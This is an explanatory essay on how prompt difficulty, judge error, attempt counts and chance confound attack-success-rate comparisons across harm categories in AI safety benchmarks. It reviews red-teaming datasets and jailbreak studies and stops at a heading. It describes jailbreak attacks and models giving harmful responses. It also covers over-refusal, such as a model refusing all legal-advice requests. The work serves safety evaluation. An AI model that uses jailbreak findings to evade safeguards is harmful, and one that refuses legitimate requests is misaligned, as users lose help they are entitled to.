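# Calibrating prompt difficulty so that harm categories can be compared in AI safety benchmarks

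## Why a higher attack success rate need not mean a weaker category

A safety benchmark measures how often a language model gives harmful answers to a fixed set of prompts. The prompts are requests that a model should not fulfil, sorted into harm categories such as cybercrime, self-harm or copyright. A judge decides whether each response counts as harmful. The judge can be a person or a simple rule, such as a search for refusal phrases, but it is often another language model. The results are reported as one rate of harmful responses per category. Treating the category with the highest rate as the model's weakest assumes that the prompts in each category are equally hard to answer safely, and the rates alone don't show whether they are.

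Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, carried out the whole procedure for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They sent 264 prompts, 24 in each of eleven categories, to eight models whose weights are public, first in plain wording and then rewritten with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's refusals. A group of language models judged the responses. For the plainly worded prompts, it rated 1.56% of responses as harmful in the violent crimes category and 20.31% in the sexual content category, a thirteenfold difference.

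Figures of this kind are attack success rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which a judge rules the model's response harmful, under a stated number of attempts:

ASR = (goals that drew a harmful response) / (goals tried)

Maple and colleagues use "attack success rate" only for the rewritten prompts and call the figure for plainly worded prompts a baseline unsafe-response rate, but both are calculated the same way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the unit is the goal. Each prompt states an attacker's goal, and the rate is the share of those goals the attacker reached, however many tries it took.

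Attack success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts per prompt. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues make this calculation because a published comparison set one attack method's 89% success rate, based on the most promising of 392 responses per prompt, against another's 31%, based on a single response. Extra attempts also distort the gap between categories, even when the model and prompts stay the same. Suppose a model's chance of giving a harmful answer is 1% per attempt on one category's prompts and 5% on another's. The gap is four points with one attempt, about 53 points with 50 attempts (39% against 92%), and about two points with 392 (98% against nearly 100%).

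### Where a category gap can come from

Even when the number of attempts is fixed, a gap in attack success rate between two categories can come from the model, the prompts, the judge or chance.

Most readers would attribute a higher attack success rate in one category to the model. Its developers may have trained it thoroughly to refuse help with weapons but hardly at all to refuse requests for defamation. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which presents a Chinese safety benchmark, interprets its own results this way. Average harmful-response rates under attack ranged from 18.27% to 23.59% across seven categories, and the paper concludes that vulnerability depends on the category. It adds that figures pooled over several attack methods show where failures concentrate but do not identify a single cause.

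Differences between the prompts are harder to rule out. Maple and colleagues ran a pool of about 12,000 prompts through twelve models. In each category they kept the prompts that had drawn harmful responses from at least two models, ranked them by how many models had answered safely, and passed the top 75 to two reviewers, who chose 24 that were clear and easy to rewrite. This makes sense for studying jailbreaks, which need some refusals to overcome. But a category with many prompts that exactly two models failed could fill its 75 places with those alone, while a category with few would have had to include prompts that four or five models failed. Maple and colleagues state that the prompts are not a random sample of each hazard. The 1.56% and 20.31% figures each describe 24 chosen prompts, and another 24 might have given quite different figures. Some prompts may not belong in their category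 at all. Chouldechova and colleagues dispute one published set of category rates partly because many of the supposedly harmful requests were harmless.

Rewording alone can undo a gap. In plain wording, suicide and self-harm had a rate of 14.06%, nine times that of violent crimes. After the jailbreak rewriting, with the same goals and the same models, the two rates were 16.05% and 16.67%. Sexual content, the worst category in plain wording, dropped to seventh of eleven. Someone who wanted to know whether these eight models are weaker on self-harm than on violent crime would get a clear yes from one version of the requests and a no from the other. (Some of the change may be the judge's doing, since jailbreaks also produce stranger responses, which are harder to judge.)

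A judge makes two kinds of mistake, and Chouldechova and colleagues write their combined effect as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate of harmful responses. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of safe responses that it flags. The paper uses the formula to compare models, but it applies equally to categories. For example, two categories might both have a true rate of 10%, with a judge that catches 90% of the harmful responses in each. If the judge flags 2% of the safe responses about violence and 15% of the safe responses about financial advice, the expected measured attack success rates are 10.8% and 22.5%.

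There is decent evidence that judges behave differently across harm categories. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge the same responses, and found them more reliable on violence and similar overt harms than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Unlike the other five, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice responses unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice. A benchmark's advice category would therefore look alarming with Haiku as the judge, though it might look fine with another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of four automated judges against 6,642 human labels, also found that accuracy varied by category. However, people labelled only responses that an earlier judge had flagged, so the audit's low accuracies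 apply to suspicious-looking material and are little evidence of how accurately judges rate ordinary refusals.

Maple and colleagues also checked their own judge against human labels. It missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates cannot have held in the benchmark run, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would push every category's rate to roughly that level or above, and the highest category rate, even under attack, was 22.66%. The judge's errors must therefore depend heavily on what it is judging, and Maple and colleagues warn that they may vary by hazard. The judge's rules also differ by category. In most categories, a response fails if it treats the harmful act as acceptable or gives material help with it. For privacy and sexual content, only material help counts.

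The remaining explanation is chance. Each plain-wording rate in the MLCommons results is based on 192 responses (24 prompts given to eight models), so 1.56% is 3 responses and 20.31% is 39. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but it could easily explain the gap between defamation (22 responses) and self-harm (27).

For a single model the counts are far smaller. If a model has a true rate of 10% in all eleven categories and answers 24 prompts in each, any one category has about an 8% chance of showing no harmful responses and about a 9% chance of showing five or more, which is a rate above 20%. Across the eleven categories, there is about a 60% chance that at least one shows no harmful responses, and about the same chance that at least one shows more than double its true rate. More prompts would reduce this error but would not correct for a difference in difficulty or a biased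 judge.

### Separating ability from difficulty

Exam marks pose the same problem. A mark of 60% on a hard exam may reflect more knowledge than 75% on an easy one, and the marks alone do not show which exam was harder. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that addresses this by estimating test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together, from the pattern of responses. On a safety benchmark, the test-takers are language models and the questions are prompts. A safe response scores 1, like a correct answer, and a harmful response scores 0. A difficult prompt is therefore one that is hard to answer safely. Even a blunt request for something seriously harmful is an *easy* prompt if nearly every model refuses it.

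The simplest of these models has one parameter per prompt and bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability of a safe response as

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the model's safety ability, an unobserved quantity that makes safe responses more likely. The prompt's difficulty is b, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. The probability of a safe response depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half, so a prompt's difficulty is the ability at which safe and harmful responses are equally likely. As ability rises above that point, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it.

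Both quantities are measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. A model that gives four safe responses for every harmful one has odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.4, so its ability is about 1.4 logits above the prompt's difficulty. Winsteps' *Logit and Probit*, a help page for software that fits Rasch's model, gives 1.4 logits as the distance between a 50% and an 80% chance of success. Each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

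| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Chance of a safe response | Expected ASR, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 88% |
| −1 | 27% | 73% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

Let a model have ability 1 in two harm categories, and let the judge make no mistakes. Every prompt in category A has difficulty −2, and every prompt in category B has difficulty 1. In category A the model's ability exceeds the prompts' difficulty by three logits, so its expected attack success rate is 1 − 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or about 5%. In category B ability equals difficulty, so the expected rate is 50%. This tenfold difference comes entirely from prompt difficulty, because the model's ability is the same in both categories and expected rates are not affected by chance.

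The size of the gap also depends on the model being tested. A much safer model, with ability 4, has expected attack success rates of about 0.2% and 5% on the same two sets of prompts. The gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to less than five, although the two sets still differ in difficulty by three logits. Someone comparing the two models' category gaps in percentage points might conclude that the safer model's developers had fixed a weakness in category B, when the model is safer across all categories.

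Differences in prompt difficulty can hide a real weakness as well as suggest a false one. Suppose a third model has ability 0 in category A and ability 2 in category B, so it is weaker in A. Against the same prompts, its expected attack success rates are 12% in A and 27% in B, and a reader comparing only those rates would wrongly conclude that it is weaker in B.

Rasch's formula assumes that all prompts separate safer models from less safe ones equally well. The two-parameter model (2PL) drops that assumption by adding a second number for each prompt, its discrimination, a:

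P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination (*a*) sets how steeply the probability of a safe response rises around the prompt's difficulty. Take a prompt of difficulty 1 and two models of ability 0 and 2. If *a* is 0.5, their chances of a safe response are 38% and 62%, so the prompt barely separates them. If *a* is 2, the chances are 12% and 88%. A model of ability 1 has a 50% chance either way, so difficulty is still the ability at which a safe response has a 50% chance. If *a* is 1 for every prompt, the formula reduces to Rasch's. Some textbooks, like *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models* (Harris, 1989), print both formulas with an extra constant of 1.7 in front of *a*, which changes only the units.

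Researchers have recently begun applying these methods to AI safety. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, uses the two-parameter formula for the probability that a model resists an attack, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fits it to six safety benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted it to eight benchmarks with responses from up to 192 models. Their data were inconsistent with the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight, which is a good reason to prefer the two-parameter formula to the first when there are enough models to support it.

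Ability, difficulty and discrimination can't be observed directly, so a computer program estimates them from a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. It searches for the values that would make that grid most probable. A prompt that even the models with good records tend to fail gets a high difficulty estimate. The search needs some variation in the responses. Harris notes that a widely used program of the 1980s could give no estimate for a question that everybody, or nobody, had answered correctly. Likewise, if every model refuses a prompt, its difficulty is low, but the responses don't show how low.

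### What exam boards can do that benchmarks cannot yet

Testing organisations use these models to compare people who took different tests. *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (Livingston, 2020) describes fifty or more candidates taking a test on computers at the same time. Each candidate gets a different random selection of questions and a score that accounts for their difficulty. Comparing harm categories this way would require a single safety ability to govern responses in all of them, at least approximately, and each prompt to be equally hard for any two AI models with the same ability.

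According to Livingston, a history exam with questions on government, technology and the arts can still come close enough to measuring a single ability. Safety tests may not, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that no single ability could summarize their eight benchmarks.

The categories would also need a common scale, which the formula does not provide because only the difference θ − b affects the responses. If every model were one logit weaker in a category and every prompt in it one logit easier, each probability would stay the same. To tell weak models from hard prompts, an analyst has to assume that something, such as a prompt, a model or an outside rating, has the same meaning in both categories. Such a reference point is called an anchor, and exam boards have standard designs for supplying one.

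They also have far more test-takers. Livingston considers calibration adequate with at least 150 responses per question for the one-parameter model and 250 for the two-parameter model. The MLCommons benchmark tested eight models, so it has eight plain-wording responses to each prompt.

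## What existing red-teaming datasets put in their harm categories

The difficulty of a category's prompts depends on who wrote them, what instructions the writers followed and which drafts they discarded. Seven datasets from 2022 to 2024 supply many of the prompts researchers still use. Their builders often fixed the number of prompts per category, and some also controlled the wording, but none matched the categories on difficulty.

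### How researchers wrote and selected the prompts

The oldest of the seven datasets, from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), consists of conversations in which 324 crowdworkers, paid by Anthropic, tried to make its chatbots misbehave. The workers saw a few example topics but chose their own, and the instructions encouraged them to stay within what they could tolerate. They produced 38,961 attacks, and about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of them. The attacks span twenty categories, and the contents of each depend heavily on what those 50 or so people chose to try.

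Anthropic also assigned the workers at random to one of twelve versions of its chatbot, and 17,739 of the attacks went to a single version. A blunt request may succeed against a weak model, but stronger models require more inventive attacks. Each worker rated their own success from 0 to 4. These ratings are the closest thing in the dataset to a record of difficulty, but they depend on both the strength of the attack and the weakness of the model.

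Researchers reuse AdvBench (2023) more than any other dataset, according to *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests and no categories, so any per-category rate for it relies on labels that someone added later. Its developers wrote some examples by hand and had a language model without safety training generate more, according to *UnifiedBench* (de Sá, de Senna and colleagues).

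Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) also used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to write the questions in *Do-Not-Answer*. The questions cover 61 specific risks, grouped into twelve types of harm. GPT-4 tended to refuse, so they gave it an invented chat history in which it had already supplied examples. The set has 939 questions, from 28 on adult content to 136 on sensitive information about organisations and governments. They wanted only questions that a responsible model should not answer directly, because that makes responses easier to judge. If a question had an innocent reading, they added a risky scenario or dropped the question. They acknowledge that this may have biased the mix of questions.

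Filtering can also change a dataset's difficulty directly. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier set of 317 prompts whose makers had removed everything that either GPT-4 or Claude answered. The remaining prompts were easy, at least for those two models. The MLCommons team did the opposite, keeping only prompts that at least two models had failed. Neither set's failure rate can be used to estimate how often models fail on such requests in general.

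*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 prompts written by hand, 20 in each of five harm areas. The prompts are deliberately blunt because the test was meant as a quick check for gross failures. It exposed such failures in 2023. Across 15 models, 20% of responses were unsafe, ranging from none for Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 to about 70% for Dolly v2. The rates varied much less between harm areas, from 18% for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders to 25% for scams and fraud.

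Half the prompts in each area are questions and half are commands. This balance is useful because the commands drew unsafe responses 23% of the time and the questions 18%. Had one area consisted mostly of commands, part of its rate would have come from grammar. (The questions and commands ask for different things, so Vidgen and colleagues draw no conclusion about the effect of wording itself.)

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *SORRY-Bench* that ten earlier datasets leaned towards topics such as fraud and sexual content, which were nearly three times as common as self-harm. Their own dataset balances the categories, with ten prompts in each of 44, all written as commands, and adds 20 rewordings of every prompt. Rewording prompts with technical vocabulary raised the share of requests that models fulfilled by 8 to 19 percentage points in all eight models tested. Turning commands into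 questions lowered it by 13 points for one Mistral model but raised it by two for GPT-4o.

Fulfillment rates still differed widely between categories, even though each category had the same number of prompts and the prompts were grammatically uniform. On average, 56 models from 2024 and earlier fulfilled only 9% to 11% of requests in the harassment, child-related crime and sexual crime categories, but most of them usually gave legal advice when asked. The ten legal-advice prompts may simply be harder to refuse, since many people have good reason to ask for legal advice.

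Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all ten legal-advice requests, which most other models answered. The prompts and the judge were the same, so the difference comes from the models rather than from prompt difficulty. A difference between one model's rates on legal advice and harassment could also reflect prompt difficulty, because the prompts change along with the topic.

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes its 314 harm categories from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. Language models drafted five to ten prompts for each category, and people edited them. The team then added two versions of each prompt, one in an uncommon dialect and one that appeals to an authority, to make the prompts more effective against models with safety training. The benchmark has 5,694 prompts, about 18 per category, or roughly six requests in three wordings each. These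 18 prompts carry less information than 18 separate requests would, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the others.

Models refused prompts least often in the categories of advice in regulated industries, automated decision-making and political persuasion. A prompt on automated decisions might describe a bank customer's finances and ask whether to approve a loan, and a model fails if it simply makes the decision. That rule is defensible, but such a prompt differs greatly from a request for hate speech, the category that models refused most consistently. Refusal rates also varied within categories. Under self-injury, models refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders, so the category's overall rate depends on how many prompts cover each topic.

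For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to condense four companies' usage policies, then wrote their requests by hand. They removed or altered requests that people would often make for innocent reasons, and they wanted a good share of requests that a search engine could not satisfy. In a small check, one of the researchers found answers on Google for 10 of 20 AdvBench requests but for none of 20 HarmBench requests that come with background material.

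| Dataset | Prompts | Categories | Prompts per category | Writers | Steps that affect difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team dialogues | 38,961 | 20 | No set number | Crowdworkers, on topics they chose | None, though workers rated their own success |
| AdvBench | 520 | None | n/a | Language model, from handwritten examples | None known |
| Do-Not-Answer | 939 | 12 | 28–136 | GPT-4, with human editing | Removal or rewording of ambiguous questions |
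| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 5 | 20 | Researchers | Deliberately blunt; equal numbers of questions and commands |
| HarmBench | 510 (400 text-only) | 7 | 22–100 (usable text prompts) | Researchers | Screening for innocent uses; some requests that a web search cannot answer |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44 | 10 | Earlier datasets and researchers | Commands only, plus 20 rewordings of each |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 314 | About 18 | Language models, with human editing | Two rewordings meant to get past refusals |

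### How current models score

Several of these sets are now too easy to show differences between current models. HELM Safety is a public leaderboard that runs models through five safety datasets. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed its results as of June 2026, and counted a response as a pass only if both of the leaderboard's judges gave it a perfect score. Mean pass rates were still 0.92 to 0.94 on the Anthropic dialogues, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful prompts in XSTest, a dataset built mainly to catch needless refusals. The mean on HarmBench was 0.67.

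*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports how many models scored near the ceiling. On a set of 1,000 Anthropic dialogues, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, compared with 19 of 77 on HarmBench and none of 82 on AIR-Bench 2024.

Saturation leaves few failures to compare between categories. At a pass rate of 0.93, a model fails an average of between one and two of the 20 prompts in each SimpleSafetyTests area, so a ten-point gap between two areas could reflect a difference of only two prompts.

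Models still score well below the maximum on AIR-Bench 2024, partly because it includes categories such as automated decision-making, where developers may not want their models to refuse. A prompt can be difficult in the statistical sense because developers disagree with the benchmark's definition of a safe response, so the low scores don't necessarily make AIR-Bench 2024 the better test of serious failures.

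### Topic and form in HarmBench

HarmBench is a good place to see how a category label can carry other differences with it. Of its 400 text-only prompts, Stewart and colleagues could use 398:

| Harm category | Usable prompts |
|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 |
| Cybercrime | 67 |
| Misinformation | 65 |
| Illegal activities | 63 |
| Chemical and biological weapons and drugs | 56 |
| Harassment | 25 |
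| General harm | 22 |

The same 398 prompts also divide by form into 199 direct requests, 100 requests to reproduce protected text, and 99 contextual requests, which come with background material such as a profile of the intended target.

Those last 100 prompts make up the entire copyright category, and no other category contains prompts of this form. If a model does badly on them, the data cannot show whether it gives copyright little weight or is poor at refusing requests to recite text. Testing more models or collecting more responses would not help, because both explanations predict the same failures on the same prompts.

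The original benchmark also judges copyright differently, counting a response as harmful only if it contains the protected text. In the other categories a clear attempt is enough, so malware that doesn't run still counts. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the low attack success rates on copyright to this stricter standard. They also found that the rates rose for the largest models, probably because smaller ones could not reproduce the text. If so, a model could look safe only because it had not memorized the text. HELM Safety uses the same two language models as judges for every category, which addresses the difference in judging but not the difference in form.

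Most of the other categories contain both direct and contextual requests, and Mazeika and colleagues found considerably higher attack success rates on the contextual ones. A category's rate therefore depends on its mix of the two. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 10% of direct requests and 40% of contextual ones, whatever the topic. A category in which a fifth of the prompts are contextual will have a rate of 16%, and one in which half are contextual will have a rate of 25%. The nine-point gap is due entirely to the mix of requests.

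An analyst can avoid this by comparing direct requests only with direct requests, but the numbers soon become small. Harassment has 25 prompts in total, before any division by form. Averaged over all the models and attacks that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the seven categories had fairly similar rates, so the problem is less serious for the overall averages than for individual models, whose category profiles differed substantially. (Stewart and colleagues' statistical tests also suggest that more than one ability lies behind the scores.)

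### Direct requests and described situations in a Kazakh dataset

A newer dataset, *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), has categories of nearly equal size but the same kind of entanglement. It contains 5,717 short Kazakh prompts that native speakers wrote in the style of children and teenagers. Each of the eleven categories has between 506 and 562 prompts, which the team presents as a basis for fair comparison between categories. Similar sizes give the categories similar sampling error but do not make their prompts alike.

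Prompts about illegal goods and activities, and about vulgar language, more often make a direct request, while those about self-harm, family and school pressure more often describe a situation and leave the harm implicit. The categories also differ in grammar, with a question mark in 76.7% of the health prompts and 14.2% of the family prompts.

Zaghouani and colleagues tried 91 prompts from each category on GPT-4o and used a keyword search to detect refusals. The model refused 53.8% of the prompts on illegal goods and activities and 5.5% of those on family. Categories with more direct prompts did not always have higher refusal rates. GPT-4o refused only 17.6% of the prompts on vulgar language, one of the more direct categories, and 47.3% of those on self-harm, one of the less direct.

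A bigger problem is that many of the prompts should be answered. The published examples include a child asking whom to talk to about wanting to hurt themselves, and another asking whether constant shouting at home is normal. Refusing either would be a poor response. Zaghouani and colleagues make the same point about the family, school and child exploitation categories. But they interpret the 8.8% refusal rate on racist content as a sign of weaker guardrails, even though their sample prompt in that category asks whether it is racist to tell someone to go back to their country. The 8.8% is not evidence of weakness without an assessment of what GPT-4o wrote. The team plans to label prompts as explicit or implicit and add difficulty tiers, which would make the categories easier to compare.

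### Merging three datasets under one set of labels

When datasets define their categories differently, one remedy is to relabel them all in the same way. De Sá's team did this for AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench (100 harmful requests in ten equal categories) to find out whether a model's weakness in a category is a stable property or a product of the dataset.

The merged set includes all 520 AdvBench requests, HarmBench's 200 direct requests and the 80 JailbreakBench requests that did not duplicate the others. Two people sorted the AdvBench requests by hand. The team settled on seven categories, including a new one called compliance, which covers requests that are not dangerous but break the rules of a specialised chatbot, such as asking a customer-service assistant to discuss competitors. The existing datasets had too few examples of this, so the team wrote ten, bringing the total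 to 810 requests.

de Sá and colleagues then tested two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, on ten prompts from each category. Human reviewers found seven harmful responses out of 70 for each model, and in both cases four of the seven were in the compliance category. The paper concludes that safety training is less effective at keeping a model within its assigned role than at preventing conventional harms.

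Chance is an unlikely explanation. If seven failures fell at random among 70 prompts, the probability that four or more would land in one particular group of ten is about 0.6%. But the team wrote the ten compliance prompts itself, while the other sixty came from public datasets that developers have known for years and may have trained against. The compliance requests are also harmless in themselves, so a model has less reason to refuse them. The conclusion about safety training could be right, but the results on these ten prompts are not enough to rule out the other explanations.

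Giving prompts the same label doesn't make them equally difficult, because sorting them by topic doesn't change their wording, their ambiguity or how they were originally filtered. AdvBench supplies 64% of the prompts in the merged set, all of them commands, and the rest come from authors who followed different rules. Two categories with different shares of AdvBench prompts can therefore differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to harm.

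The merged dataset gives cybercrime prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench the same label, so a researcher could run the same models on both sets and check whether the rates agree. If they differed, the label would be covering prompts of unequal difficulty. Ten prompts per category are too few for this check, but the full set of 810 might be enough for the larger categories.

### From prompt sets to rankings

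Researchers use category rates like these to make public claims about where AI models are weak. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 20 commercial models in ten safety domains, using a tool from Contreras's own company, Aymara AI. The mean safety score was 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Contreras calls the privacy and impersonation score evidence of an industry-wide weakness.

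| Safety domain | Mean safe responses, 20 models |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% |
| Malicious use | 91.8% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% |
| Illegal activities | 84.6% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% |
| Copyright | 76.6% |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% |

The tool generated 25 prompts per domain from a short written policy. Contreras gave it handwritten examples for three domains (hate speech, copyright and sexually explicit content), and for sexually explicit content also gave it detailed instructions to make the prompts more challenging. The intended difficulty therefore varied by domain. This does not explain the bottom of the table, because privacy and professional advice used the default settings, and hate speech came third despite the handwritten examples.

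The content of the prompts probably matters more. The published misinformation examples are questions about familiar false claims, such as whether vaccines cause autism. A model passes by answering correctly, which most of the 20 models could do without safety training. Impersonation prompts require more restraint, because writing in a public figure's voice is often satire or fiction. Contreras acknowledges that developers may view such writing this way and set looser limits.

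Other datasets use the misinformation label for different kinds of requests. AdvBench includes requests to write fake news and fake reviews. When Wan and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3-8B on AdvBench with an automated attack, a human annotator found 26 harmful responses, at least 14 of them to misinformation requests. In Contreras's table, by contrast, misinformation appears to be the safest domain. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the models and conditions differ, but the content of the prompts is an obvious reason for the contrast.

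The choice of judge can also change a category's measured harm rate. HarmBench's own classifier missed those 14 misinformation responses, and OpenAI's moderation tool, which has no misinformation category, also missed many. A researcher who relied on either tool would have reported a lower misinformation rate for the same responses.

If the two means are treated as one model's rates, the gap between misinformation and privacy is about 4.2 logits. The table cannot show how much of that gap comes from harder prompts and how much from lower safety ability.

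Contreras tested whether the differences between domains were statistically significant, and they were (p < .001). But the test treats the 20 models as the source of random variation and the prompts as fixed. After Contreras removed prompts that the tool had scored inconsistently, 22 remained in each of the privacy and misinformation domains, and every model answered the same 22. If the privacy prompts happened to be unusually hard, all 20 models would score lower on them, and the result would look more consistent. The test shows that models do worse on these privacy prompts than on these misinformation prompts. Extending that to privacy in general would require evidence that another 22 privacy prompts, written by someone else under the same policy, give a similar score.

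## A jailbreak study of 16 categories and what its gaps can show

Contreras sent models plain requests. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, also compared harm categories under attack, using 17 jailbreak methods and nine language models, all from 2024 or earlier. Chouldechova and colleagues use the study to show how little a gap between categories may reveal about a model. (They worked from an earlier version, which covered eight models.)

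Chu and colleagues merged the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into one list of prohibited uses and tested 16 of them as categories. They chose ten questions for each category, some from earlier datasets and some from a language model, and two people checked that every question violated the policy for its category. Each model answered the 160 questions as written and again under each attack, except that five attacks could not be used on the four models accessed through an API. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses.

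| Harm category | ASR, plain questions | ASR under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 3% | 42% |
| Hate, unfairness or harassment | 6% | 40% |
| Terrorist content | 8% | 37% |
| Disinformation | 8% | 49% |
| Privacy breach | 8% | 43% |
| Physical harm | 10% | 42% |
| Malicious software | 15% | 47% |
| Safety filter bypass | 26% | 56% |
| Third-party rights violation | 29% | 54% |
| Risky government decisions | 34% | 48% |
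| Unauthorized professional practice | 78% | 67% |
| Well-being infringement | 79% | 67% |
| Adult content | 83% | 64% |
| Political activities | 86% | 70% |
| Impersonation | 88% | 64% |
| AI usage disclosure | 94% | 67% |

The figures are averages over the nine models and, in the last column, over the attacks. Chu and colleagues say the bottom six categories have higher rates than the others, with or without an attack. Political activities is their main example. OpenAI's policy prohibited political campaigning, yet this category had the highest attack success rate of all 16 on GPT-3.5 (85%) and GPT-4 (89%). They suggest that such requests seem less harmful, so the people who rated responses during safety training may have paid them less attention. Developers may also have accepted some violations to keep their models useful.

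The plain-question rates make this harder to interpret. Attacks raised the average rate in the top ten categories but lowered it in all of the bottom six. One likely reason is that some models detected the attacks. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 39% of the plain questions but to none under the AIM jailbreak. The average rate under attack therefore depends partly on how well a model detects familiar jailbreaks, regardless of the topic.

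### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a clinical trial. Doctors care about the patients in a trial mainly because their survival is evidence about a wider population. In the same way, the rate on 160 questions is an estimate of something wider, namely the probability that an attack would succeed on a goal drawn from some population of goals. For a single attempt without a jailbreak, they write this probability as

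α = P(s(L(P); P) = 1), with P drawn from D

P is a harmful prompt, L(P) is the model's response to it, and D is the population of prompts. The function s equals 1 if an expert applying a clear policy would call the response harmful. Researchers can't observe s or all of D, so they use a judge in place of s and a list of prompts in place of D. A full definition also includes the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access to the model.

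On this account, two rates are meaningfully comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that the underlying probabilities would be evidence for the claim if researchers knew them exactly. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment fails this condition, however many patients take part. The second is measurement validity, which requires the observed rates to be accurate estimates of those probabilities. Whatever the sample size, this condition fails if questions don't belong in their category or if the judge makes more mistakes on one side of the comparison.

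Comparing two harm categories means running the same model and the same attacks on prompts from two populations, D_A and D_B. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that benchmark builders have no principled way to make those populations equally difficult and often don't try. A benchmark could therefore contain the equivalent of a novice test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate.

Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain every gap in the study. If the questions within each category were equally hard, and the political questions were harder to answer safely than the terrorism ones, Rasch's formula would predict the same gap, in logits, for every model. The actual gap is about 0.5 logits for Vicuna (68% on terrorist content and 78% on political activities) and about 3.2 logits for GPT-4 (24% and 89%). GPT-4 therefore seems to have had some protection against terrorism requests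 that Vicuna lacked. This check is rough, because Vicuna faced five attacks that GPT-4 did not, and questions with unequal discrimination could also make the gap vary between models.

### An audit of ten political questions

Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political questions against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force during the study. That version barred users from performing or facilitating political campaigning or lobbying, including producing campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. They found that answering one question would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

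The one clear violation is a question about how to reach undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it. Most of the other questions ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign emails or help build a lobbying system, without naming a candidate, an issue or an audience, so a model can say yes without campaigning for anyone. Two of the borderline questions leave out the word "political", and Llama 3 treated one of them as a question about marketing. The two questions that Chouldechova and colleagues judged not to be violations ask for policy proposals and for social media posts. Llama 3 asked for more details in both cases.

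If no answer to the two questions the audit cleared could be a violation, a model's true rate in this category could be at most 80%, yet GPT-4's published average was 89%. If answers to the seven borderline questions can't be violations either, the maximum is 10%.

The judge's instructions may have added to the problem. A response counted as a success if it did more than rephrase the question, gave the information the attacker wanted, and contained some of what the question requested. Willingness to help was enough to meet the last requirement. If a prompt asks whether the model can do something, "yes, I can" arguably meets all three.

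Chu and colleagues included questions with harmless-looking answers because they classed each question by whether the request itself violated a policy, regardless of how models respond. Their example is a request for copyrighted song lyrics, which remains a violation even if models readily supply them. This rule makes sense for lyrics, but it works less well for a question that requests nothing specific.

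The rule also depends on which company's policy applies. Only OpenAI's and Microsoft's policies explicitly covered political activities, according to the paper's comparison. Yet the paper reports similar results for Meta's and Google's models as though they were the same kind of failure.

The audit also has limits, because it covers only one category in depth and reflects the judgment of researchers who were already arguing that the comparison was invalid. They also quote three adult-content questions, about topics such as dating apps and subscription websites, that seem plainly harmless. The published audit doesn't extend to categories such as illegal activities, where models gave harmful answers to only 3% of the plain questions. Harmless questions are less likely there, because models rarely refuse them that often.

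### When the prompts come from real users

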